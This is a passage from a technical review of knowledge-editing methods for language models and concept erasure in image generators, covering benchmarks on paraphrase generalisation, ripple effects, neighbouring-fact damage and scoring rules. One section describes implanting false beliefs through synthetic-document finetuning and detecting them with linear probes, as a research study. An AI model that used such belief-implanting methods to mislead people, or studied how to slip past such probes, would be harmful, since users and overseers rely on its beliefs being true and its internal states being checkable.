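Liu and colleagues made such measurements on 200 samples from S2RKE, a benchmark of edits that change several facts about one subject, such as Apple's chief executive and its headquarters. All these facts share a key, so the matrix cannot give each its own target value. MEMIT-Merge, a variant of MEMIT, therefore searches for a single target value that makes the model give all the new answers.

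Liu and colleagues expect an edit to carry over to another wording when the *deviation* is no larger than the *tolerance*. The deviation is ‖ΔW(k̃ − k₀)‖, where k₀ is the key in the edit prompt and k̃ is the key in the other wording. The tolerance is the size of the largest random disturbance to the target value at which the model still gives the right answer to the original prompt, say 90% of the time.

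The tolerance averaged 92.9 for edits to a single fact but only 23.3 for joint edits. The gradients for different facts about the same subject were almost at right angles, so the search had to find one vector that met several unrelated constraints, and the vector it found lay in a narrow region. The deviation averaged 26.1, just over the joint-edit tolerance, and dropped to 17.4 when Liu and colleagues replaced C with the identity matrix. They call this the *Covariance Trap*. C⁻¹ is large in the directions that ordinary text rarely uses, so it magnifies small differences between wordings that lie in those directions.

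The measurements support this account better than the accompanying derivation does. To show that the deviation is roughly ‖C⁻¹δ‖, the derivation assumes that KᵀC⁻¹δ is close to zero, where K holds the edited keys. But with R for the residuals, the deviation is exactly

‖R(I + KᵀC⁻¹K)⁻¹KᵀC⁻¹δ‖,

so under that assumption it would be close to zero too. Replacing C also changes how much of the requested edit MEMIT's soft objective makes, and a weaker edit would show a smaller deviation.

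Liu and colleagues tested their method, RoSE, on questions phrased as instructions, and these results are more persuasive. RoSE replaces C with the identity matrix and averages the search gradients over differently worded prompts.

| Editor on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Efficacy | Paraphrases | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 26.0% | 38.7% | 64.3% |
| MEMIT | 50.5% | 44.7% | 63.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 63.8% | 49.6% | 63.5% |
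| MEMIT-Merge | 75.5% | 52.8% | 63.8% |
| RoSE | 86.7% | 63.8% | 63.3% |

Putting C back into RoSE lowered both efficacy and the paraphrase score, so the identity does contribute. But the gain may not extend to ordinary edits. For an edit to a single fact, the deviation of 26.1 is far below the tolerance of 92.9, so by the study's own criterion the trap should rarely stop such an edit from carrying over to a paraphrase. RoSE also needs every fact about a subject at once, so it cannot be used when facts arrive over time. On facts taken from long conversations, its F1 score (overlap with the correct answer) was only 21.9%, compared with 15.9% for MEMIT-Merge.

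Liu and colleagues go further and call C redundant for locality (specificity). When the identity matrix replaces C, the change in another subject's output is proportional to k∗ᵀk, which is nearly zero if the keys of different subjects are nearly orthogonal. This fits the last column of the table, where specificity fell by only half a point.

Kwon and colleagues' work on Moir suggests the opposite, because the text used for C strongly affected how much mathematical and coding ability remained after editing. But Liu and colleagues looked at keys for names and at factual questions about other subjects, while Kwon and colleagues tested general abilities after thousands of edits, including tasks where the keys are for lines of code or steps in a calculation rather than names.

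Small overlaps also add up. Suppose 2,000 separately computed edits each overlap with an unrelated key by 0.04, and their residuals point in unrelated directions. For keys and residuals of equal length, the combined change in the unrelated output is about 0.04 × √2,000 ≈ 1.8 times the change that one edit makes for its own subject. Replacing C with the identity is reasonable to try when editing a few facts about one company, but the evidence for doing so with a batch of thousands is missing.

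### Old answers that come back

An edit can pass a paraphrase test and still fail when the prompt contains the old answer. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) call this *superficial editing* in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*. In their example, ROME changes the US president from Joe Biden to Donald Trump in LLaMA3-8B-Instruct. The edited model completes "The President of the United States is" with Trump, but returns to Biden if the prompt starts with a question about whether Biden is the president.

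The test used three kinds of prefix: a Wikipedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated, and a question that contains the old fact. The table shows how often the edited model went back to the old answer, as a share of cases.

| Editor on LLaMA3-8B-Instruct | Wikipedia summary | Repetition | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 49.5% | 30.7% | 29.1% |
| ROME | 55.0% | 61.7% | 38.4% |
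| MEMIT | 52.8% | 40.2% | 37.2% |
| AlphaEdit | 72.5% | 68.2% | 34.5% |

All four had an efficacy of 100% on the same facts. AlphaEdit, the newest of them, did worst with two of the three prefixes.

These rates overstate how often an average edit fails, because Xie and colleagues built their test set by keeping cases that met their definition of superficial editing. Part of the effect may have little to do with editing, since naming an answer in a prompt can sway an unedited model too. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*, put sentences such as "Microsoft was founded by Steve Jobs" in front of questions about other companies. In about 35% of cases, unedited GPT-J gave the answer named in the sentence a higher probability than the correct one.

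Edits hold up better under milder tests. *SUIT* (Park, Kim and Jo, 2025) used CHED, a dataset that puts related sentences before the edit prompt. After sentences about the old answer, AlphaEdit's edits held 88.6% of the time and MEMIT's 73.6%. After sentences about the new answer, the figures were 94.2% and 77.8%.

To find out where the old answer comes from, Xie and colleagues took internal states from a run with the prefix and inserted them into a run without it. At the last token of the subject, the prefix weakened the new answer in the early layers but did little to strengthen the old one. The old answer entered later, at the end of the prompt, through particular attention heads that ROME and MEMIT leave unchanged. In image generators too, an erased concept can reappear through inputs that the edit did not cover.

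### New answers where they do not belong

The opposite failure is also common. Zhang and colleagues describe an edit that makes Steve Jobs the founder of Microsoft, after which the model answers "Steve Jobs" when asked which college the founder of Microsoft attended. They call this *editing overfit* and built a benchmark, EVOKE, to measure it. The figures below are the average probabilities that GPT-J gives to the edit's new answer on questions where that answer is wrong.

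| Kind of question, with an example | No edit | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step: "Which university did the founder of Microsoft attend?" | 0.3% | 41.0% | 25.8% |
| Another fact about the subject: "When was Microsoft founded?" | 0.6% | 54.2% | 33.5% |
| An unrelated question after a statement of the new fact | 4.6% | 26.1% | 18.3% |

The result in the second row occurs because the key is the same for every relation. The edit pushes the answer towards "Steve Jobs" just as strongly when the question is about a date as when it is about a founder, and the later layers often don't filter this out. After a ROME edit, the probability of the correct answer to these other questions fell from 7.0% to 1.8%. ROME's penalty against essence drift is too narrow to prevent this.

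On two-step questions, the edit raised the probability of the correct answer from 5.2% to 18.0%, but in 65% of cases the correct answer was still less likely than "Steve Jobs" or its equivalent. A test that checks only whether the correct answer became more likely would show the improvement but miss this larger error.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, Learn the Inference (LTI), constrains the edited model's intermediate states to resemble those of an unedited model that has the new fact in its prompt. With ROME on GPT-J, LTI cut the new answer's probability from 41.0% to 11.1% on two-step questions, and from 54.2% to 10.2% on questions about other facts about the subject. The probability of the correct two-step answer stayed about the same, at 17.2%, so LTI suppresses the misplaced answer without improving the model's reasoning with the new fact.

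### Facts that should change with the edit

An edit should change some facts that the request never mentions. The simplest example is the same fact in reverse. If the Space Needle is in Paris, it belongs among the landmarks of Paris. But the prompt "A famous landmark in Paris is" does not contain "Space Needle", so the key for that name never enters the edited matrix. The edit then has almost no effect unless the key for "Paris" happens to overlap with the key for "Space Needle". This is why Meng and colleagues needed a second edit for the other direction.

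In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) use *ripple effects* to mean all the changes to other facts that an edit implies. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, sorts its tests into six categories. One of its edits gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The scores in the table come from Park and colleagues, who made 100 single edits to facts about well-known subjects.

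| Category | Test for the Prince edit | AlphaEdit | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Prince is now Carminowe's sibling | 21.0% | 18.8% |
| Compositionality I | The profession of Prince's sibling | 48.2% | 25.6% |
| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Subject aliasing | The sibling of Prince Roger Nelson | 100.0% | 13.1% |
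| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling | 100.0% | 7.4% |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is unchanged | 59.7% | 22.0% |

AlphaEdit preserves other facts about the subject much better than MEMIT does, but models edited with it are hardly better at drawing logical conclusions. Park and colleagues' method, SUIT, removes from the key what many subjects share and limits the target's change to two directions. It raised logical generalisation to 25.7% but also scored zero on Compositionality II.

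A plausible explanation for the zeros is that a question about the founder of Paisley Park Records does not contain the name "Prince". The model has to work out who the founder is, and by then the computation may be past the edited layers or at a token whose key is very different from the key for "Prince". However, ROME averaged 37.7% on such questions with GPT-2 in Cohen and colleagues' original experiments. They tested only edits that had succeeded and questions that the model could answer beforehand, and they counted an answer as correct if the right name appeared anywhere in 20 generated tokens. Some categories also have few questions. Preservation has about one for every two edits, so AlphaEdit's perfect score is based on a small sample.

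ROME's logical generalisation on GPT-J was 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects but only 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest this is because a popular subject has more related facts, all of which would need to change together.

An edit that fails to propagate to a related fact usually still disrupts the model's old answer. In 200 such failures of ROME on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the model repeated the old answer in 20.5% of cases. It gave no real answer, with phrases such as "unknown", in 45%, and produced a wrong name or unrelated text in 34.5%.

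The same models can often draw the right conclusion when the new fact is in the prompt. Cohen and colleagues left the weights unchanged and used a prompt that begins "Imagine that" and then states the fact. On LLaMA, this beat ROME by 29 percentage points on average. The models therefore have much of the reasoning ability they need, but they don't apply it to the fact stored by the edit.

### Editing the consequences too

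If an edit does not change the facts that follow from it, the editor can work out those facts and edit them as well. *ChainEdit* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) automates this. It mines 3,120 candidate rules from Wikidata, a public database of facts, by finding relations that often occur together, then uses the language model to select the rules that hold in general. One rule is that a person's mother is the spouse of their father. When an edit makes Carol the father of Alice, ChainEdit queries the model for Carol's spouse, gets "Mary", and edits Alice's mother to be Mary in the same batch.

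Adding extra facts to the edit raised MEMIT's logical generalisation on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 18.6% to 58.7%. But the success rate of the original edits fell from 99.8% to 90.0%, because the extra facts often concern the same subject and so conflict at one key. MEMIT-Merge, which gives these facts a shared target, reached 61.5% logical generalisation, and 98.2% of the original edits succeeded.

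The method mostly fixes what its rules cover. With MEMIT, accuracy on two-step questions rose only from 34.3% to 37.4%. The editor also has to make some choices that logic leaves open. If an edit makes two people siblings, either one's father could be the father of both, and no rule can determine which fact should change.

Dong and colleagues also object to how RippleEdits scores these tests. A question may depend on an intermediate fact, such as which city a university is in, that the benchmark takes from Wikidata. If the model has that fact wrong, it can reason correctly from the edit and still fail. They made three alternative versions of the test, which drop such questions, rebuild them from the model's own version of the fact, or state the fact in the prompt.

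The newest attempt handles facts that should change and facts that should stay in the same calculation. In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) first measured how five editors affected both kinds of fact on GPT-J. On average, 62.5% of the facts that should have changed with the edit did so, and 64.7% of the facts that the model had right and should have kept became wrong.

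Their method, JNO, builds a list of related facts of both kinds and then plans all the target values together. The reason for joint planning is a simple inequality. If the edited matrix W′ sends key kᵢ to target vᵢ and key kⱼ to target vⱼ, then

‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖ ≤ ‖W′‖ ‖kᵢ − kⱼ‖,

where ‖W′‖ is the most that the matrix can stretch any vector. Two keys that lie close together can have distant targets only if W′ stretches the difference between them a great deal. JNO therefore searches for targets that minimise

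Σᵢ −log P(oᵢ∗ | vᵢ) + α Σᵢ (1 + dᵢ)‖vᵢ − Wkᵢ‖² + β Σᵢ﹤ⱼ sᵢⱼ‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖².

The first sum makes each new answer oᵢ∗ likely. The second limits the change for each key, more strictly if the key resembles one the editor wants to protect, with dᵢ measuring the resemblance. The third keeps the targets of neighbouring keys together, with a weight sᵢⱼ that grows as the keys get closer. AlphaEdit's formula then computes the new weights. If the planned targets don't produce the intended answers, JNO does not make the edit. This happened for 3.7% of requests on Llama 3.

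| 839 RippleEdits edits, LLaMA3-8B | AlphaEdit | SUIT | JNO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit succeeds | 99.2% | 98.7% | 96.2% |
| Logical generalisation | 60.5% | 61.6% | 72.1% |
| Two-step questions | 43.2% | 48.4% | 58.2% |
| Relation specificity | 55.7% | 58.2% | 72.4% |

Declined requests count as failures here. Huang and colleagues gave every editor the related facts to edit along with the original request, so AlphaEdit's 60.5% does not contradict the 21.0% that Park and colleagues found. Comparing the two figures suggests that listing the consequences produces much of the improvement, to which JNO's joint planning then adds. The lists are fairly reliable. In an audit of 600 requests from three datasets, 89.7% of the lists had only valid entries and no conflicts.

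A list of this kind covers facts one or two steps away from the edited fact. Nobody can list everything that would be different if a fact were true, and a model that had learned the fact in training would not need the list.

### Closed-form edits and training on documents

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how far a new belief extends beyond such lists. They compared AlphaEdit with system prompts and with *synthetic document finetuning*, which trains a model on many invented documents written as if a false claim were true. Most experiments used Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and one false fact at a time.

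The 24 facts fell into four groups of decreasing plausibility. The first group concerned events after the model's training data ends, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025. The second contained false versions of earlier events, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to the LIV tour in 2022. The third contained subtle technical errors, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The fourth contained egregious errors, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

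Each fact came with several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true. For AlphaEdit, Slocum and colleagues split this description into single-sentence claims and had another model rewrite each one as a subject, a relation and a new object, for example changing the best temperature for baking a cake from 350°F to 450°F. For the training method, they generated 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers, and mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages. They trained the model on this mixture with LoRA, which learns a small low-rank addition to the weights. For prompting, they wrote 20 system prompts and kept the most convincing one.

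The tests covered three aspects of belief:

- **Use in other tasks.** The model wrote code for a smart oven, answered questions about burn safety in commercial bakeries, or estimated a bakery's maintenance budget. The questions on safety and budgets never mentioned the baking temperature.
- **Resistance to challenge.** The experimenters told the model that its recent training contained something false and asked for its real view. They also had it look for errors in a text that assumed the false fact, and had a second model argue against the fact over four turns.
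- **Internal representation.** Linear probes, simple classifiers trained on the model's activations, tested whether it represented the claim like a true statement or a false one.

AlphaEdit did poorly throughout. It often installed one aspect of a fact, but the edited model seldom used the fact in tasks or in reasoning about its effects, and did not maintain the belief when challenged. System prompts worked well in tasks, but the model often abandoned the claim when challenged. Models trained on documents used the false facts in tasks and estimates, and usually defended them in debate, except for some of the egregious ones.

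The probe results for training were similar. A probe trained on general knowledge classified most claims implanted by documents as true and the original facts as false, again except for the egregious ones. In a harder test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and trained probes specifically to separate true claims from false ones. These probes identified most of the false facts, but missed all of those about events after the training data ends and three of the five about earlier events.

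Longer reasoning, up to 1,200 tokens, also made a negligible difference to how often Qwen3-32B stated the six false facts implanted by training. The model changed its answer partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

AlphaEdit fails because its key, the vector at the last token of the subject, also carries information about the words before that token. For a claim such as the 52–48% result of the 2022 Kansas abortion amendment, the subject has to be long enough to identify the vote, which makes the key noisy. If the editor shortens the subject to "the amendment", the model can't connect the claim to the others. The best rewrites had subjects and objects of very few tokens, close together in the sentence. Adding more rewrites of each claim did not consistently improve results.

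The methods compared here require unequal effort. The documents come to about 20 million tokens and cost roughly $80 to generate for each fact, whereas AlphaEdit works from a list of sentences. AlphaEdit's designers also meant it for short associations, not multi-paragraph stories. These results are therefore weak evidence against using it for a simple change to one association.

The variety of the training text matters, not just the amount. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied how many different prompts they used to generate them. When all the documents were paraphrases of the same description, the model did about as well on direct questions as it did with varied documents, but much worse on tasks that used the fact indirectly. A method can therefore pass paraphrase tests without connecting the fact to the rest of the model's knowledge, whether it uses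 a formula or gradient descent.

Document training also has side effects. The trained models tended to bring up the implanted subject in unrelated conversations. A model trained on a false story about the approval of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, mentioned the drug when someone asked about careers in health policy. Mixing in web pages and starting each synthetic document with a fixed tag reduced this but did not remove it. Whether a model treated the implanted claim as true could also depend on the task. A model trained on the inverse-cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

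## Testing whether neighbouring facts and concepts survive

An edit that changes a model's answer for the Space Needle's location from Seattle to Paris should not change its answers about Seattle's other landmarks. But the edit changes the matrix's output for almost every key, so an answer about another landmark stays the same only if the change at that landmark's key is too small to change the answer after passing through the later layers.

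### How much of an edit reaches another key

ROME's update is ΔW = Λ(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ, so the output for another key k changes by

ΔW k = Λ(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk.

The product (C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk is a single number. Putting in the formula for Λ gives

ΔW k = p(k∗, k) (v∗ − Wk∗), where p(k∗, k) = (C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk / (C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk∗.

In *Knowledge in Superposition*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024) study this spill-over using the coefficient p, the fraction of the requested change that k also receives. It equals 1 for the edited key and 0 for a key whose output does not change, and it can be negative or greater than 1. A single MEMIT edit to one layer makes a smaller change everywhere, but the change at k is still p times the change at k∗.

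Because C⁻¹ weights the overlap, ordinary similarity between keys can mislead. In the two-dimensional example, with C = diag(4, 1), k∗ = (1, 1) and a requested change of 2, four other keys fare as follows:

| Other key | Cosine similarity to k∗ | p | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, −1) | 0.51 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.71 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| (0, 1) | 0.71 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | −0.6 | −1.2 |

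The keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally similar to k∗, but the output for (0, 1) changes four times as much as the output for (1, 0). The key (1, −1) is at right angles to k∗, but its output still changes.

Hu and colleagues calculated p for every pair of subjects from 128 CounterFact facts, in eleven models with up to 13 billion parameters. Most values were close to zero, and they clustered more tightly there in the larger models of each family. An edit therefore usually has little direct effect on an unrelated subject. But a few pairs had values near 1. In GPT-J's first layer, p was 1.00 for the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky, and also for Mac OS X 10.1 and Windows 8.1.

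Hu and colleagues suggest that the model treats these pairs alike because the knowledge is closely related, but shared tokens are a simpler explanation. Attention and the MLP run in parallel in each layer of GPT-J, so the first MLP receives only the current token, and any two names that end in the same token have the same key there. The highest p among the other pairs was 0.13, for Windows 2000 and the Honda S2000. Editors normally change later layers, where the key also reflects earlier tokens, so the values of 1.00 don't apply to a normal edit. Shared endings can still matter when the key includes context. In GPT-2 Large, whose first MLP receives the output of attention, p for the Honda and Windows 2000 was 0.41.

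Spill-over from an edit doesn't reliably match how close concepts are in meaning either. A ROME edit that changes GPT-2's answer to where cheese comes from can also shift its answers for cheddar, feta and gouda, but leave its answer for the French word "fromage" unchanged. An edit to "cheddar" can even affect "cheese" more than "cheddar" itself. The results also vary with how the prompts are worded.

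The coefficient p describes the edit's effect at the neighbour's own key. If the prompt mentions the Space Needle before it asks about Pike Place Market, the matrix also receives the edited key, and attention can carry the resulting output to the end of the prompt. The model may then say the market is in Paris even if p for the market is zero.

### Random facts, neighbours and reminders of the edit

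Specificity scores depend heavily on which other facts the tester chooses. Meng and colleagues warn that zsRE's random facts are an insensitive measure of damage, because edits mostly spill over to related subjects. For each edit, CounterFact provides ten prompts about subjects that share the edit's relation and its old answer. If an edit changes the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English, these subjects are other native French speakers, such as Montesquieu.

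A year later, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) introduced a harder version of this test, CounterFact+, in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*. They had noticed what they call "loud facts". After they used ROME to edit GPT-2 Medium so that it placed the Louvre in Rome, mentioning the Louvre led the model to say that Obama was born in Rome. CounterFact+ therefore puts the edit's own sentence before each neighbourhood prompt. For example, a prompt for Montesquieu's native language begins with the edited statement that Darrieux's mother tongue is English.

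The table compares the three tests on GPT-2 XL. The zsRE scores and the plain fine-tuning row come from Meng and colleagues, and the rest from Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues.

| Editor on GPT-2 XL | zsRE: random facts | CounterFact: neighbours | CounterFact+: neighbours after the edit sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 24.2% | 78% | 52% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 23.2% | 40% | – |
| Fine-tuning with a cap | 23.4% | 71% | 38% |
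| ROME | 24.2% | 76% | 14% |
| MEMIT | – | 77% | 32% |

Plain fine-tuning appears to lower the score by only one percentage point on zsRE, but it nearly halves the score on CounterFact. ROME looks almost harmless on both, but its score drops to 14% on CounterFact+.

The unedited model also scores 26 points lower on CounterFact+ than on CounterFact, so the fair comparison is between edited and unedited models on the same prompts. ROME scores 2 points below the unedited model on CounterFact and 38 points below it on CounterFact+. Of the three methods tested on both, capped fine-tuning scores lowest on CounterFact but highest on CounterFact+. This is only a partial success, because capped edits often fail on paraphrases, and weak edits have less effect to spread to neighbouring facts.

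Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, repeated the comparison on newer and larger models with 1,683 single edits. They also tested other facts about the edited subject, such as the colour of the Eiffel Tower after an edit placing it in New York.

| Model | Editor | Neighbours alone | Neighbours after the edit sentence | Other facts about the subject |
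|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | None | 82.4% | 62.0% | 79.7% |
| | ROME | 80.3% | 30.4% | 11.9% |
| | MEMIT | 81.4% | 38.0% | 25.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 87.2% | 64.3% | 92.7% |
| | ROME | 82.2% | 52.2% | 29.4% |
| | MEMIT | 82.5% | 30.6% | 17.4% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | None | 80.6% | 58.3% | 83.8% |
| | ROME | 72.7% | 8.8% | 15.1% |
| | MEMIT | 77.5% | 16.2% | 35.2% |

Scores on neighbouring facts fall by at most 8 points when the prompt doesn't mention the edited subject, and by 12 to 75 points when it does. The larger model, GPT-NeoX, is no safer, since it has the lowest scores when the edit sentence comes before the prompt.

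Wang and colleagues trace much of this damage to attention. After an edit, some attention heads at the end of the prompt give far more weight to the last token of the edited subject. Larger shifts in attention weights correlated with a higher probability of the misplaced answer, at 0.49 for neighbours and 0.62 for other facts about the subject. To test whether the shift causes the errors, they copied the original model's attention weights into ten adjacent layers of the edited model. This cut the probability of the misplaced answer by more than half on both tests.

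ROME and MEMIT leave the attention weight matrices unchanged, so the shift in attention must come from the new output at the subject's token. The proposed remedy therefore changes the search for the target value, penalising any candidate that makes a head attend to the subject more than the most attentive head in that layer did before the edit. With ROME on Llama 3, this raised the score for other facts about the subject from 29.4% to 47.7%, while generalisation fell from 99.5% to 96.9%. The unedited model scored 92.7% on those other facts, so most of the loss remains.

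### Scoring the answers

Even with well-chosen prompts, the scoring rule can miss damage or report damage that didn't occur. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, asked an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct 2,000 of zsRE's specificity questions. Its answers matched the dataset on only about 33% of them, so roughly two thirds of the questions concern facts the model got wrong before any edit.

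Requiring the exact reference answer is too strict, since a reply of "MIT" does not match "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". Even on questions the model answered correctly in its own words, it matched the reference string only 0.5% of the time. A common alternative supplies the reference answer one token at a time and counts how often the model ranks the next token first. This measure barely separates facts the model knew (40.6%) from facts it did not (37.6%), because "Institute of Technology" is easy to guess after "Massachusetts", whatever the question was.

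CounterFact's comparison of two probabilities is as lenient here as it is for efficacy, since the fact about Montesquieu counts as intact even if the edited model would now answer "Italian". Liu and colleagues also found that strengthening the preservation term changes the usual scores only slightly, so the scores are a poor guide to choosing its weight.

Their alternative needs no reference answers because it compares the model's next-token probabilities before and after the edit, for example using Kullback–Leibler divergence. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues had used the same measure in 2023 and found that, on GPT-J, putting the edit sentence before the test prompt increased the divergence about fivefold for ROME and elevenfold for MEMIT. Divergence measures how much the model's behaviour changed, but not whether it got worse, so someone still has to read the answers that changed most.

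Testers also disagree about how to find the neighbours. CounterFact picks them by shared facts, although p depends on keys. Wang, Gu and colleagues argue in *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) that links between facts predict poorly which ones an edit will damage, and that similarity between embeddings predicts this better. Their results support the first claim more than the second. After 50 ROME edits to randomly chosen facts, perplexity on facts with no chain of links to the edited ones rose 72% as much as on facts one link away. When they grouped facts by similarity, perplexity rose about as much for the closest facts as for those with no connection. Fifty ROME edits may have damaged the model too broadly for any grouping to matter, and plain similarity also lacks the weighting by C⁻¹.

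### Similar and associated concepts in image generators

UCE's formula has the same structure as MEMIT's, so erasing one concept also moves the projections of concepts whose embeddings overlap with it. *EraseBench*, a benchmark from Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, tests what happens to the pictures. It covers more than 100 concepts with four kinds of relationship:

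| Relationship | Erased | Should disappear too | Should survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects that look alike | Cat | Kitten, tabby, British shorthair | Tiger, cheetah, lynx, panther |
| Artists with similar styles | Van Gogh | A description of his style without his name | Cézanne, Émile Bernard |
| Members of one category | Goldfish | A description without the name | Guppy, clownfish |
| Familiar pairs | Sun | Solar star | Moon |

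A language model proposed related concepts, and people removed those that image generators already drew poorly. Each concept has more than ten prompts, and Amara and colleagues generated ten images per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4.

They compared UCE with four methods that involve training. ESD fine-tunes the model away from the concept. Receler adds a small trained "eraser" layer after each cross-attention layer. AdvUnlearn trains the model against prompts designed to bring the concept back. MACE trains a small module for each concept and merges the modules with a closed-form step. A UCE edit took about four seconds of GPU time, while ESD, Receler and AdvUnlearn each took roughly an hour.

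The table shows how often CLIP recognised the requested concept. Low numbers are better for erased concepts and their paraphrases, and high numbers are better for the rest.

| Method | Erased object | Its paraphrases | Similar objects | Erased artist | Similar artists | Other half of a pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 86.5% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 72.3% | 69.0% | 88.5% |
| UCE | 41.8% | 68.3% | 82.7% | 21.1% | 61.0% | 86.1% |
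| MACE | 15.6% | 37.7% | 66.4% | 20.2% | 49.2% | 70.7% |
| ESD | 24.5% | 50.5% | 65.9% | 15.1% | 40.3% | 70.6% |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7% | 39.1% | 64.3% | 14.5% | 27.4% | 64.6% |
| Receler | 8.1% | 20.0% | 65.4% | 8.7% | 22.8% | 57.5% |

All four trained methods substantially damage related concepts. Scores for similar objects fall by about 20 points, and scores for similar artists fall by between 20 and 46. Recognition of members of the same category falls from 92.1% to 66.9% after MACE, 60.1% after AdvUnlearn and 36.7% after Receler.

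UCE preserves neighbouring concepts best but erases objects least thoroughly. Weak erasure explains part of its advantage, since an edit that leaves 42% of cats recognisable also changes tigers less. It doesn't explain all of it, because UCE and MACE erased artists about equally well (21.1% and 20.2% still recognisable), yet similar artists were recognisable 61.0% of the time after UCE and 49.2% after MACE.

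The effects vary widely between concepts, which the averages don't show. After UCE erased "cat", recognition of tigers fell only from 100% to 90%, but recognition of lynxes fell from 94% to 69%. Erasing "goat" with UCE reduced recognition of sheep from 99% to 37%, a larger loss than ESD, MACE or AdvUnlearn caused. Erasing "goldfish" left recognition of clownfish at 100% but reduced recognition of guppies from 65% to 39%. UCE failed to erase "seal", and recognition of seals rose from 53% to 74%. Among the pairs, erasing "lock" reduced recognition of "key" from 98% to 83%, while erasing "sun" barely changed recognition of "moon".

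Amara and colleagues also included hot-air balloons and houses as unrelated concepts in their tests of erased animals. In the three cases they report, CLIP recognised the balloon or house in every image, whichever method had edited the model. A tester who looked only at unrelated concepts would find no damage, as with zsRE's random facts.

The benchmark also includes a group of sensitive concepts, such as guns, nudity, kimonos and Christian crosses. Amara and colleagues took the harmonic mean of scores for erasing a concept, extending the erasure to paraphrases and preserving similar concepts. UCE scored higher than AdvUnlearn and Receler for category members (62.6) and pairs (76.1), but lower for visually similar concepts, with 63.2 to Receler's 68.5.

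UCE's advantage shrinks when the measure is image quality instead of recognition by CLIP, which can recognise a tiger even when its legs are misplaced. A model trained on human ratings scored images of neighbouring concepts for visible defects, with higher scores for fewer defects. Erasing "cat" with UCE lowered the score for its neighbours from 87.7 to 72.4, slightly below MACE (73.5) and AdvUnlearn (74.6). UCE did better than both when the erased concept was "goat", "lock" or "goldfish", but its score still dropped by 6 to 10 points.

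UCE's result was between these two on an automated question-and-answer test, which checks details of the prompt one at a time, such as whether the picture contains the animal. For concepts that should have survived, the score fell from 77.6 to 74.3 after UCE, 67.9 after MACE and 68.6 after AdvUnlearn. UCE also did some harm in a human evaluation. Eleven people compared 50 pairs of images of non-target concepts, each with one image from the original model and one from the model edited with UCE. They preferred the original for overall quality and lack of distortion, and less clearly for how well it matched the text.

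Adding the neighbours to the preserve list only partly protects them. When Amara and colleagues erased "cat" and preserved tigers and panthers, those animals looked better but still had defects. Preserving houses, elephants and boats did not help. As they preserved more animals close to "cat", cats themselves began to reappear, because a matrix can't easily give nearby inputs very different outputs. JNO's planning has to respect the same limit. Erasing synonyms together with the main concept raised the average defect score for visually similar concepts from 71.9 to 78.3, where higher is better. Erasing an unrelated concept at the same time left it at 71.4.

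### A test set for a single edit

The experiments suggest which prompts an editor should run before accepting the Space Needle edit. Paraphrases and logical consequences need tests of their own.

| What to test | Example | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects with the same relation and old answer | Where is Pike Place Market? | The market moves to Paris |
| Names that share tokens or have a high p | Where is Napes Needle, a rock in the English Lake District? | The rock moves to Paris |
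| Other facts about the subject | How tall is the Space Needle? | "Paris", or a height that has changed |
| A neighbour after the edit sentence | The Space Needle is in Paris. Where is Pike Place Market? | "Paris" more often than from the unedited model |
| An unrelated question after a mention of the subject | I photographed the Space Needle. Where was Obama born? | "Paris" |
| Random facts, mathematics and code | A sample of ordinary tasks | A lower score than before |

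Anyone who can make the edit can also calculate p. One pass of the model over a name gives its key, and one product of that key with C⁻¹k∗ gives p. The editor can rank thousands of names this way and test those with the largest positive or negative values. MEMIT changes several layers, and each layer has its own ranking.

If the relation can have several correct answers, as with Prince's siblings, the editor should also check that the earlier answers survive.

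For an image generator, the equivalent list contains synonyms, look-alikes, artists of the same school, subjects commonly paired with the edited concept and a few unrelated subjects. Someone should look at the images as well as the recognition scores, because a concept can survive in a distorted form.

The editor should run every prompt on the unedited model as well, for comparison. If that model already placed Pike Place Market in Portland, a wrong answer after the edit is not evidence that the edit did harm. The editor should also check changes in probability, since a correct answer that has become less probable may turn wrong after the next edit or when the prompt is reworded.

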